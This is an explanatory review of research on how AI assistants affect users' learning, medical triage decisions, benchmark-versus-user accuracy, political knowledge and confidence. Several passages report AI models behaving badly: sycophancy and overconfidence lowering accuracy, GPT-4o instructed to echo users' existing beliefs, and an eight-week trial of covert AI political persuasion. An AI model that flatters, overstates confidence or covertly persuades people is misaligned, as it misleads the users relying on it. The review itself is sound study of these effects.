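All of these trials were short, and the researchers chose the tool. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China, who chose for themselves. They had up to 30 months of records, including weekly homework and monthly closed-book exams. In June 2025 they asked the students when they had first used generative AI. About 80% had used it by then, most often Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

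The researchers estimate that six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been. Their average assignment took about 45 minutes instead of 64, but their monthly exam scores were 20% lower.

The press widely repeated the second figure, sometimes without its unit, as Zhang (2026) did in *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth*. The figure is a percentage of the baseline mean, the average score of students who had not yet started using AI. It does not mean that scores fell by 20 percentage points or that a fifth of students failed. If the average had been 70 marks out of 100, the loss would be 14 marks.

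Researchers often compare studies by *effect size*, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores are spread. The fall in exam scores is 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a fall that large would take a student from the middle of the year group to about the 8th percentile. But the 1.4 is inflated because each student's score is an average over seven to nine subjects. Strong and weak subjects partly cancel out, so averages are less spread out than marks in any one subject, and a smaller spread makes the effect size larger. The fall in mathematics alone was 22% of the mean, or 0.84 standard deviations, which would take the same student to about the 20th percentile. That is still very large; the gap in the second trial by Liu and colleagues was 0.2 standard deviations.

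To estimate how much of the fall, if any, AI caused, Strömberg and colleagues compared students who chose to use it with students who did not. Their method, *difference-in-differences*, takes the change in users' scores since the month before they started using AI and subtracts the change in the scores of students who never started. If users' scores fell from 100 to 80 while the others' stayed at 100, the estimated effect would be −20. The estimate is causal only if both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without AI, which nobody can observe.

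The assumption is plausible here because the two groups had almost identical scores for the ten months before the users started. The estimated loss was also larger for heavier users, at 5% for students who reported up to an hour of AI use a week and 30% for those who reported five hours or more. The obvious alternative explanation is that students who lose interest in school start copying from a chatbot and stop revising at about the same time. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students in the data had scores that fell by more than 20% over six months without using AI, even though few students used it in 2022 and 2023 and some must have lost interest then too. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses a different comparison, based on how easily AI can solve a problem and whether anyone supervises the student. It also found that students spent less time on mathematics problems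 and learned less from them.

AI use probably did lower these students' exam scores, but the 20% estimate is harder to believe and should not be treated as precise. Students saved less than three hours of homework time a week, or 5–6% of their total study time, and it would be surprising if that alone lowered their marks by a fifth. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students also used AI for other schoolwork, and that those who skip practice may learn less in class. But the students reported the starting dates and weekly hours from memory, and an observational study can't rule out every other change in their lives as a cause.

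The evidence on entrance exams is weaker because each student takes them only once or twice, so there is no series of earlier scores to compare. The reported falls of 24% on the high school entrance exam and 18% on the college one apply to students who had used AI for at least two years, and few had started that early. The average fall across all users was about 7%. The effect on monthly exams may be shrinking. After five months of use, it was about 25% for students measured in early 2023 and 16% for those measured in June 2025.

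These records also show that homework scores can stop being a good predictor of exam scores when students use AI. Among students who did not use AI, those with higher homework scores also had higher exam scores. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, higher homework scores went with lower exam scores. After more than five months of use, 81% of users were finishing homework faster than the quickest non-users. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users had exam scores similar to theirs. These users may also have differed from other users in ways such as having stricter parents, so making everyone spend longer on homework would not necessarily restore exam scores.

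### When people only want the result

Students do homework to learn, but people do most other work for the result. A shop owner who asks for a spreadsheet formula has been helped if the formula works. Testing whether the owner could write it alone assumes that the owner will someday have to work without the assistant, which may never happen.

Teaching also takes time. The student in Sydney who asked ChatGPT for hints did not finish the task, while classmates who pasted it in were done in minutes. Someone who doesn't intend to learn C would be better served by the classmates' approach. Withholding an answer can also be paternalistic, since people who want a lesson can ask for one. When an adult asks for a formula and gets a question back, a company that knows almost nothing about them has decided how they should spend their time.

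This argument is good for many requests, but it is weaker when people don't know what they are giving up. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the students in the Turkish trial who used AI overestimated how much they had learned. Strömberg and colleagues point out that when a decline is spread over six months, students and parents may not recognize its cause. Someone who chooses speed over learning while believing they have lost nothing hasn't weighed the two. Liu and colleagues add that some skills are needed for later ones. A child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even if a machine can do the fractions.

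Understanding matters when users must check the result, make a decision based on it, or do a similar task alone, and when they have asked to learn. Otherwise, task success is usually the right measure.

The first is an experienced programmer who has written dozens of functions for reading dates and asks for another. A developer can measure how well the assistant did by running the function against tests the model hasn't seen and by timing the job, including the programmer's review of the code. The programmer's learning gain will be close to zero because they already have the understanding needed to review the code, so it shouldn't count against the assistant. A programmer who delegates everything for years might lose some of that skill. Liu and colleagues cite research on this risk, including a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, but they note that most of the earlier evidence is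 correlational.

A first-year student may send the same request for an assignment. The function will earn the same marks whoever writes it, but the course is meant to teach the student to write the next one alone. The best measure is how well the student solves a new problem without the assistant, preferably some weeks later. But some students are in much the same position as the programmer, such as a biology student who needs a script to draw one graph.

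A patient with a positive test result needs something between the two. They may not care about the method, but they have to decide whether to have a follow-up test, so a correct figure is not enough if they misread it. Someone with diabetes who works out an insulin dose several times a day needs more, because sooner or later they will have to do it without a phone.

The last case is a manager who asks an assistant to write reports and then signs them. The manager's understanding affects the quality of the reports, but it may barely change the task success rate. If the assistant gets 95 reports in 100 right, a manager who signs everything will send out 95 correct reports, while one who understands the subject and corrects four of the five errors will send out 99. A developer might well ignore a difference of four points. But if the managers then request an unfamiliar kind of report and the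 assistant gets 20 in 100 wrong, the first will send out 80 correct reports and the second, still correcting four errors in five, will send out 96. A better test is to plant errors in some of the reports and count how many the manager finds, as well as how many correct reports they send back by mistake.

### Developers' policies on reliance

Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes a similar view of reliance. Askell and colleagues accept reliance that people would endorse on reflection, but they treat reliance differently if someone "has expressed a desire to improve their own abilities", or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in the person's interest. They want Claude to consider "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests", while avoiding paternalism and respecting people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Anthropic's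 *Disempowerment patterns* also treats reliance as a matter of degree, and distinguishes people who ask for direction on a minor decision from people who delegate all their decisions.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that OpenAI's models should "empower users to make their own best decisions", which includes working out what users are trying to achieve and giving them critical feedback. This is closer to the patient's needs than to the student's. But many of the rules are only defaults. The *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that these won't suit every user, and it lets users or developers override some of them. A school could, for example, ask for an assistant that gives hints before answers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) say that an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being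 clear about their capabilities and limits. Both changes should help people who have to check the assistant's work, if the models follow them.

These policies describe what the companies want, but neither provides a way to measure whether they get it. A chat log rarely shows whether a user would, on reflection, endorse relying on the assistant. It may not even show whether "fix this function" came from an engineer or a first-year student. An assistant could ask, or offer an optional tutoring mode. That should work well for adults who know what they want. But Strömberg and colleagues note that tutoring tools are already available in China, often cheaply or free, and that most of the students they studied used general chatbots instead. They suggest that parents and teachers pay attention to how long homework takes as well as to the marks. Students who know they are being timed can make the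 work appear to take longer by leaving the page open.

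## The accuracy of users' beliefs and decisions after a conversation

Downstream user accuracy is how correct people's beliefs or decisions are after a conversation. Researchers can measure it even when people produce nothing to grade, which is often the case. For example, a patient may decide whether to see a doctor, or a voter may come to believe that crime is rising.

### Asking before and after

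The researcher asks a question that has a known answer, and each participant answers it and says how sure they are. Participants then talk to the assistant and answer again, and the researcher scores both answers against the truth. As in tests of learning, a control group shows how much people would have improved without the assistant. Language models can't yet replace the human participants, because *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that they are poor at predicting how people change their minds.

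*Just the Facts* (2026) studied people who believe conspiracy theories. Participants rated a statement of their theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), discussed it with an AI, and rated it again. The researchers excluded anyone whose first rating was below 50. This is sensible, because people can't be talked out of a belief they don't hold, but it makes a control group essential. Ratings vary a little from one attempt to the next, so some people who would usually say 45 will have said 55 by chance and been included. A group chosen for its high first ratings will therefore tend to give lower ones the second time, even without a conversation in between.

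The choice of comparison group also determines what a result means. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes a trial on misleading news images in the United States, India and Singapore, with roughly 300 to 400 people per group in each country. Besides the control group, three groups received corrections with the image's original caption and a link to its source. One received only the correction, one also received a fixed written explanation, and one could also discuss the image with a chatbot. Comparing the chatbot group with the control group shows whether the correction and chatbot together helped. Comparing it with the explanation group shows whether the conversation added anything beyond a written explanation. The trial also tested everyone without help about a week later.

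### The Brier score

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts, is a common way to score an answer and its confidence together. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gave a claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

Suppose someone wants to know whether a healthy adult can take paracetamol and ibuprofen together, which is normally safe. Before the conversation they give the true answer a probability of 0.4, so their score, where lower is better, is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. If the assistant moves them to 0.7, the score falls to (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If it moves them to 0.1, the score rises to (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, even if they are pleased with the conversation. Someone who admits ignorance by always saying 0.5 scores 0.25 every time, so a user whose average is above 0.25 would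 have done better by doing the same.

Squaring the difference gives people a reason to be honest. If someone really believes that a statement has probability q of being true but reports p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Users can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so they do best by reporting what they believe. Without the squares, someone who was 60% sure would get the best expected score by claiming to be certain. For questions with more than two options, researchers add up the squared differences for all the options. On a two-option question, this sum is twice the squared difference for one option, so scores from different studies aren't always comparable.

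Counting correct answers would be simpler, but it can hide serious harm. In a hypothetical example, 100 people answer a yes-or-no question. Before using an assistant, 60 are right and everyone is 60% sure, so their average Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Afterwards, 65 are right but everyone is 95% sure, and the average worsens to 0.65 × 0.0025 + 0.35 × 0.9025 ≈ 0.32. Five more people have the right answer, but 35 are now almost certain of a wrong one. Someone who might ring a doctor when 60% sure that their headache is harmless probably won't when 95% sure.

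Few of the studies below used the Brier score. Most recorded confidence on some other scale, or not at all, and reported accuracy separately.

### Ten medical scenarios

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, 1,298 UK adults each read one or two of ten descriptions of a patient. Answering as if they were the patient, they chose a level of care, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the descriptions and revised them until they all agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, had listed the conditions worth considering.

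Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of three language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Nobody answered before using their source, so only the control group shows how people would have managed without a model. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

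| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in their final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

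The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with a model. If a third of the people with a model named one, those odds mean that about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. About 43% of all responses were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and people in both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

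The scoring probably somewhat exaggerates the gap between the models alone and the people using them in identifying conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so naming more conditions gave more chances to match, and participants named only 1.33 on average. This problem doesn't affect the level of care, because everyone picked one option, and GPT-4o alone still did about 20 points better there than the people who used it.

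The table shows that information was lost at two points, the first before the model could give good advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the participant's first message left out important details. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person with gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are signs of bleeding around the brain. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o recommended emergency care. The other did not, and GPT-4o recommended lying down in a dark room. A doctor would have asked whether the headache came on suddenly, so this was the model's failure at least as much as the patient's.

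The second loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list, compared with 39% of the conditions in participants' final answers. So participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Some seem to have judged by tone. One participant explained a decision by saying that the AI had seemed pretty confident.

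The models' exam scores poorly predicted these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Tests with simulated patients didn't predict the results either. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most medical benchmarks leave out the hardest part, which is turning a person's vague complaint into a clear case.

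### Would newer models do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models they tested are now long out of date. Newer models know more medicine, but lack of knowledge was hardly the problem, since the old models could already name a relevant condition more than nine times in ten. Better models might ask for missing details or present one clear recommendation instead of a list, but there is little evidence yet on whether they do so well enough to help ordinary people.

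*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) covers newer models but had no human participants. A Chinese trial with a target of 6,360 people finished in July 2025, according to registry details reproduced by Syfrah (2025), a website that tracks clinical trials. Participants named up to three possible causes and chose a level of care, then used either DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. Collecting an answer beforehand improves on the design by Bean and colleagues. But the entry gives no results, and the researchers planned to exclude DeepSeek users who finished in under six minutes, while excluding search engine users only if they finished in under three. If careless people finish fast, this rule would remove more of them from the DeepSeek group and make DeepSeek look better.

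Another trial addresses the lost information directly. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, a copy of another registry entry, describes a study of 220 people at Lahore University of Management Sciences that began in July 2026. One group uses ordinary GPT-4o, and the other uses a version instructed to ask about the patient's history first and then list possible conditions, their likelihoods, and what to do. The trial should show how much of the problem better instructions can fix, although GPT-4o will be three years old when the trial ends in 2027.

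Some evidence already suggests that the losses are avoidable. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students diagnosed written cases. Those with GPT-4o, who had to enter the complete case, got the diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without it. On one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with GPT-4o were right, compared with none of the others. Medical students are also better than most people at judging a diagnosis, so the complete description alone can't explain the result.

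Having a definite subject to ask about may also help users. The review *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* reports a randomised trial on coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Patients who could put questions to an early GPT model understood the risks better than those who had only the usual talk with a doctor. The two groups were about equally satisfied, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the benefit.

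### Benchmark scores and users' scores

Medicine could be a special case, since symptoms are hard to describe. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) looked for the same gap outside medicine, using 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a benchmark developers often use to compare models. People recruited online answered some questions alone and some with help from GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and earned ten cents for each correct answer. Chang and colleagues also asked each model every question 50 times.

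Evaluators usually run this benchmark by giving the model the whole question and requiring a single-letter reply. The resulting scores differed from those of people using the model by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the model reply in its own words cut the difference to 10 points, but even these scores only weakly predicted which questions people would get right with the model's help. Across questions, the model's scores and users' scores had a correlation of about 0.45, compared with the roughly 0.9 expected if users had simply been getting the model's own answers.

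Differences between models also shrank when people used them. GPT-4o alone scored 25 points higher than Llama-3.1-8b alone. Among people who went straight to the chatbot, those with GPT-4o scored only 9 points higher than those with Llama-3.1-8b, and among people who first tried each question themselves, the gap was 5 points. The gap shrank partly because people sometimes noticed the weaker model's mistakes. A developer who switches to a model that scores 25 points higher on a benchmark therefore shouldn't expect users' scores to rise by nearly as much.

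Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern that a benchmark assumes, in which the user enters the question more or less as written and accepts the model's answer. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly all 50 times. GPT-4o had given the user the right answer in only 36% of them. In the others it had given a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the user had asked something slightly different or left out a number. Most of the errors therefore arose before the user received the model's answer, whereas in the medical study many also arose afterwards. Matching a model's answer to one of four options is probably easier than choosing among several plausible illnesses.

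On balance, people did benefit. Among those who answered first alone and then with a model, 54% of wrong answers became right and 10% of right answers became wrong, though some would have changed on a second attempt anyway. If those rates applied to everyone, someone who got half the questions right alone would rise to 72%. But someone who got more than about 84% right alone would lose more right answers than they gained. The rates surely vary with skill, so 84% is only a rough guide, but an assistant that helps beginners can still make experts less accurate.

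Before people attempted each question, Chang and colleagues asked how confident they were, but didn't ask how sure they were of the answer they gave. Their data therefore can't show whether people who ended up wrong had become less certain.

### Political knowledge

Politics is a harder test because people already have opinions and may resist correction. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials in the UK. In the main trial, 1,147 people rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale. They then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, and rated all the statements again. About half used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and the rest used a search engine. The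 two topics each person didn't research controlled for the effect of answering twice.

People believed true statements more and false statements less on topics they had researched than on topics they hadn't. In the statistical model, people's general tendency to believe true statements over false ones was 0.67, and researching a topic increased it by 0.26. The difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13.

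Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots inform people as well as search does, which goes a little further than their results support. They had decided in advance to treat any difference within ±0.05 as negligible, but the interval for the difference extends beyond that range on both sides. The results don't rule out a chatbot advantage of 0.13, which would be half the benefit of doing any research at all, or a smaller disadvantage. They do make it unlikely that these chatbots left people much worse informed than a search engine would have. People also finished faster with a chatbot, in about 18 minutes compared with about 20 for a search engine.

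In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to support whatever the user already believed, or to argue for a side picked at random. Neither instruction detectably changed the accuracy of people's beliefs. This is reassuring but a little surprising, because sycophancy can substantially lower the accuracy of a model's own answers. The instructions may have had little effect on factual statements in a short session. The UK's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, notes in its summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, that the trials covered one country and a handful of models, and that newer models may behave differently.

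Luettgau and colleagues also surveyed a separate group of 2,499 people just after the 2024 general election. Of those who had used chatbots for political information, 89% found them useful and 87% found them accurate. The trial showed that a search engine helped about as much as a chatbot, but these ratings alone might have suggested that chatbots were a great improvement on what people used before.

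### Confidence in the model's answers

Assistants usually explain their answers, and the explanations seem to raise confidence more reliably than accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The group was small, and people may feel more confident the second time they do any task. Still, a large rise in confidence with almost no rise in accuracy would worsen a Brier score.

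*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites several other experiments in which users overestimated a model's accuracy when it gave its default explanation, and relied on it more whether it was right or wrong. They were less likely to accept wrong answers when the explanation came with sources or contained inconsistencies, both of which gave them something to check that a fluent explanation alone would not.

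The style of the explanation may matter less. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people were more confident when they were right, though this was clearer in one of its two datasets than in the other. It found no sign that the kind of explanation made a substantial difference.

Part of the problem is that models are overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were correct. If a user believed every answer with 88% confidence, this gap would add only (0.88 − 0.79)² ≈ 0.008 to their expected Brier score. But the models were more overconfident on difficult questions, where users most need a warning. The paper also suggests that RLHF could worsen overconfidence if people prefer confident answers.

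Asking the model whether it is sure may not help much. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models expressed more confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message. The researchers suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's to get a less inflated estimate of its confidence. Few users would think to do this, but a developer could automate it.

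In the medical study, people were more confident when they had chosen the right level of care, so they had some sense of when they might be wrong. Users of GPT-4o were about as confident and accurate as the control group, which suggests that GPT-4o did not make them overconfident about the level of care. But they were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, although they were worse at naming the conditions.

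### Where belief scoring breaks down

These measurements require an answer key, and a good one takes a lot of work to make. Bean and colleagues needed seven doctors for ten scenarios. Chang and colleagues started with benchmark questions that other researchers had already checked for errors, then checked them again with a stronger model. Most questions people ask an assistant have no answer key. For example, nobody knows in advance whether a job offer will suit someone, and by the time they find out, many things besides the assistant's advice will have affected the result.

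A correct answer also doesn't show that the user understood it, since someone who copies the assistant can get the same Brier score as someone who works the answer out. Chang and colleagues found in pilot studies that the college mathematics questions were so hard that most people accepted the model's first answer with little discussion. Not understanding the answer may not matter to a patient who follows a correct instruction to go to hospital, but it does matter when the assistant is wrong or when the person later meets a similar problem alone.

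Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, designed a task in which copying a model's predictions wouldn't help. They asked 42 people to predict how many bicycles a rental service would hire out in an hour, using a model deliberately trained on too little data. For example, it predicted more rentals in high winds. People studied charts of how the model worked, with help from either a chatbot or a fixed list of questions and answers. Then, without that help, they made new predictions and answered questions about the model's weak points.

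On average, participants' predictions were off by 99 bicycles and the model's by 121, so participants had not simply copied it. They also identified where the model went wrong 33% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. People with the chatbot did no better than people with the fixed list, although a pilot this small could easily miss a difference. Anyone who has cycled into a strong wind could have spotted one of the errors without understanding the model, so the separate questions about the model are useful. Planting errors like those in the manager's reports in a general assistant's answers would work the same way, provided researchers told participants the truth afterwards.

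Opinions on contested topics also have no answer key. Luettgau and colleagues found that researching a topic moved people towards progressive views by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or search, but researchers cannot score whether that was an improvement. They can test whether people know how many immigrants arrived last year, but not whether people are right to think the number was too high. Even a factual test can be slanted by the choice of facts, so Luettgau and colleagues tried to balance theirs politically. For opinions, researchers can measure only how far people moved. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes experiments of that kind with over 76,000 people and more than 700 political issues. A developer who trained an assistant to produce such shifts would be training it to persuade people regardless of what is true.

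Most of these studies asked people what they believed within minutes of the conversation. Those beliefs may fade, or build up over many conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), 4,423 registered American voters enrolled in a trial in which an AI platform tried to influence their politics without telling them, and their views hardly changed. This is a good reason to be cautious about large changes measured at the end of a single session, although the trial tested covert persuasion and doesn't show that people forget what they learn when they ask a direct question.

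## Learning gains measured in controlled trials

Researchers test people on new problems without the assistant to tell whether they have learned something or are only repeating what it told them. Most of these trials take place in schools and universities, where students have to sit exams anyway.

### Computing a gain

The simplest gain is the second score minus the first. The normalised gain, which Lee and colleagues used for their mathematics learners, divides that difference by the marks the learner could still have gained, so a rise from 4 to 7 out of 10 counts as 0.5. A one-mark fall lowers the normalised gain more near the top of the scale, so a fall from 9 to 8 gives −1 while a fall from 4 to 3 gives −1/6. The normalised gain is undefined for someone who starts on 10, because the formula would divide by zero.

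Averaging learners' normalised gains (the change in score divided by the marks left to gain) can reverse the result for a whole group. Suppose that on a ten-mark test one learner goes from 4 to 7 and another from 9 to 8. Their normalised gains, 0.5 and −1, average −0.25, so the lesson seems to have done harm, although the pair gained two marks between them. The normalised gain calculated from their average scores, 6.5 before and 7.5 after, is 1/3.5, or about 0.29. Many trials avoid the problem by using a statistical model to compare the final scores of people who started at the same level.

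None of these figures shows how much the assistant contributed. *Effectiveness and students' perception of tutor-guided AI navigation in undergraduate medical education* reports a study in Sri Lanka in which some medical students used AI under a tutor's guidance. Their median score rose from 4 to 7, but so did the comparison group's. Without that group, the guided sessions would have appeared to cause the whole three-mark rise. On average, the guided students improved by 0.36 standard deviations (SD) more, which could be due to chance in a study of this size.

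Subtracting the comparison group's gain also removes practice effects (the benefit of having seen a similar test before), but it doesn't remove a ceiling effect. If nearly everyone in both groups scores 9 or 10 out of 10, the groups will look alike even if one could have answered much harder questions. Researchers can avoid this by trying the questions out beforehand and choosing ones that most people get partly right.

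Retention and transfer are harder to measure. A retention test needs the same people to come back after a delay, and if more weak students drop out of one group than the other, the comparison is no longer fair. For a transfer test, researchers must decide how different the new problem should be from the ones practised. A child who has practised 3/4 ÷ 1/2 may solve 5/6 ÷ 1/3 by repeating the steps. A word problem that never mentions division also tests whether the child knows when to divide.

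### Three trials with gains

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with a demanding alternative, active learning, in which students spend class time working through problems instead of listening to a lecture. Harvard undergraduates took one physics lesson in a well-designed active-learning class and another with an AI tutor built for the course, in randomised order. Learning gains were roughly twice as large with the AI tutor, according to *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026).

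This trial provides some of the best evidence that an AI tutor can teach, because it compared the tutor with good teaching. But the students took the test immediately after each lesson, so the result doesn't show how much they still knew at the end of term. A tutor that specialists built for one lesson also has advantages over a general assistant.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial of study mode, a ChatGPT setting that guides students with hints and checks their understanding. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. A control group used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. Two other groups used slightly different versions of study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes.

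In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group. This is a relative difference, so if the control group had averaged 60 marks, the study mode group would have averaged 69. In neuroscience, OpenAI did not detect a difference between the groups. This may be because technical problems cut into some students' time with study mode, but the microeconomics result could also be partly luck. OpenAI was testing its own product and describes the analysis as unfinished. The control group had no AI, so the trial can't show whether students learn more with study mode than with ordinary ChatGPT, which is the choice most students face.

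Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, compared two kinds of access to an AI tutor. In the trial, 334 university students studied for an exam that rewarded good results. One group had only a textbook, another could use the tutor after a period of reading alone, and a third could use it throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. Fischer and colleagues were surprised that students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to read first.

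That result is hard to reconcile with the Turkish trial, in which pupils who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on the test than pupils without AI. The results may differ because Fischer's students were preparing for an exam with a reward attached, so they had little to gain from collecting answers they didn't understand, while the pupils in Turkey had practice problems that a chatbot could finish for them.

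### Being offered a tutor and using one

Students in OpenAI's trial used study mode to varying extents, but OpenAI counted everyone who had access to it in the study mode groups. This gives an *intention-to-treat* estimate, which compares everyone who was offered a tool with everyone who wasn't. Leaving out people who ignored the tool would undo the random assignment, because people who use a tutor tend to differ from people who don't.

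*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of about 6,000 middle school students in Arizona who had access to Goblins, a mathematics website with an AI tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Goblins may have taught them more mathematics, or they may have been keener on mathematics to begin with. The study couldn't separate these explanations, and the organisation that commissioned it hopes to fund a randomised trial.

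A randomised trial can still estimate what a tool did for its users. If being offered the tool has no effect on people who don't use it, then

effect on users = effect of the offer / share who used it because of the offer

For example, if half of those offered a tutor use it, nobody in the control group does, and average scores rise by 0.1 SD, the users must have gained 0.2 SD on average.

Oreopoulos and Low report both kinds of estimate from the longest trial so far of an AI tutor in ordinary state schools. It covered 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. Pupils who were behind in mathematics were already scheduled for daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. Within each school, the researchers randomly picked one or two of the three year groups to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, provides hints and questions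 but not answers. The other year groups carried on as usual, many of them using mathematics software without an AI tutor.

The offer raised scores by 0.06 SD over a school year, and by about 0.08 SD in the second year. Pupils who took part throughout the second year gained an estimated 0.14 SD. These gains would move a pupil at the 50th percentile to roughly the 52nd, 53rd and 56th percentiles, respectively.

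Pupils left the remedial sessions when their scores improved, and by the last term 40% of those in the analysis were no longer attending. Oreopoulos and Low kept these pupils in the analysis. This diluted the estimate, but dropping them would have removed the pupils the programme had helped. When the researchers restricted the analysis to pupils still attending, the Khan Academy group had started with noticeably lower scores than the control group, so the comparison was no longer fair.

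In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers to use the 0.14 figure. It is a reasonable estimate of how much a pupil gains from a year of the programme, but the programme included exercises and videos as well as the AI. Pupils gained about as much per hour of practice as earlier studies had found for Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the AI may have added very little.

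The chat records suggest that this was because pupils made little use of Khanmigo. In the second year, 96% of pupils sent it at least one message, but the median pupil sent none on two-thirds of the days they practised, and messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were one- or two-word answers to Khanmigo's questions, or clicks on suggested prompts.

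In January 2026 Khan Academy began opening Khanmigo's chat window automatically when an exercise loaded, but pupils messaged the tutor no more often than before. Chalkbeat, an education news site, reports that Khan Academy has since redesigned its website to build Khanmigo into the exercises, but the trial ended too early to test that version. The programme may be worth having even if the AI adds nothing. It costs about $15 per pupil a year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. Tutoring programmes on average raise scores by about 0.3 SD.

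### A test one week later

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a way to give reluctant pupils a reason to ask for help. The trial covered more than 6,000 pupils in the same district during a single class period. All of them used the practice software NUMI, which showed a worked solution after a wrong answer. Half also had an AI tutor that offered a first hint and talked them through their mistakes. Separately, the researchers gave half the pupils a "mastery" rule, which required them to get three questions in a row right before moving on.

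The software also randomly assigned each pupil one of two topics to practise with NUMI. About a week later, everyone took an unaided test with two questions on each topic. The difference between pupils' scores on the practised and unpractised topics measured what they had kept from the practice session. For pupils with neither the AI nor the mastery rule, this difference was about 5 percentage points per question.

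The mastery rule made pupils look much more successful during practice. Among pupils without the AI, it raised the share who got three in a row right on the first exercise by 28.7 points and the number of questions completed by 4.6. A week later, they did no better than pupils without the rule. Some had presumably guessed until they got a lucky streak, or had got used to one kind of question. A company that judged its tutor by how many pupils reached "mastery" would have recorded a large improvement despite no detectable gain in learning.

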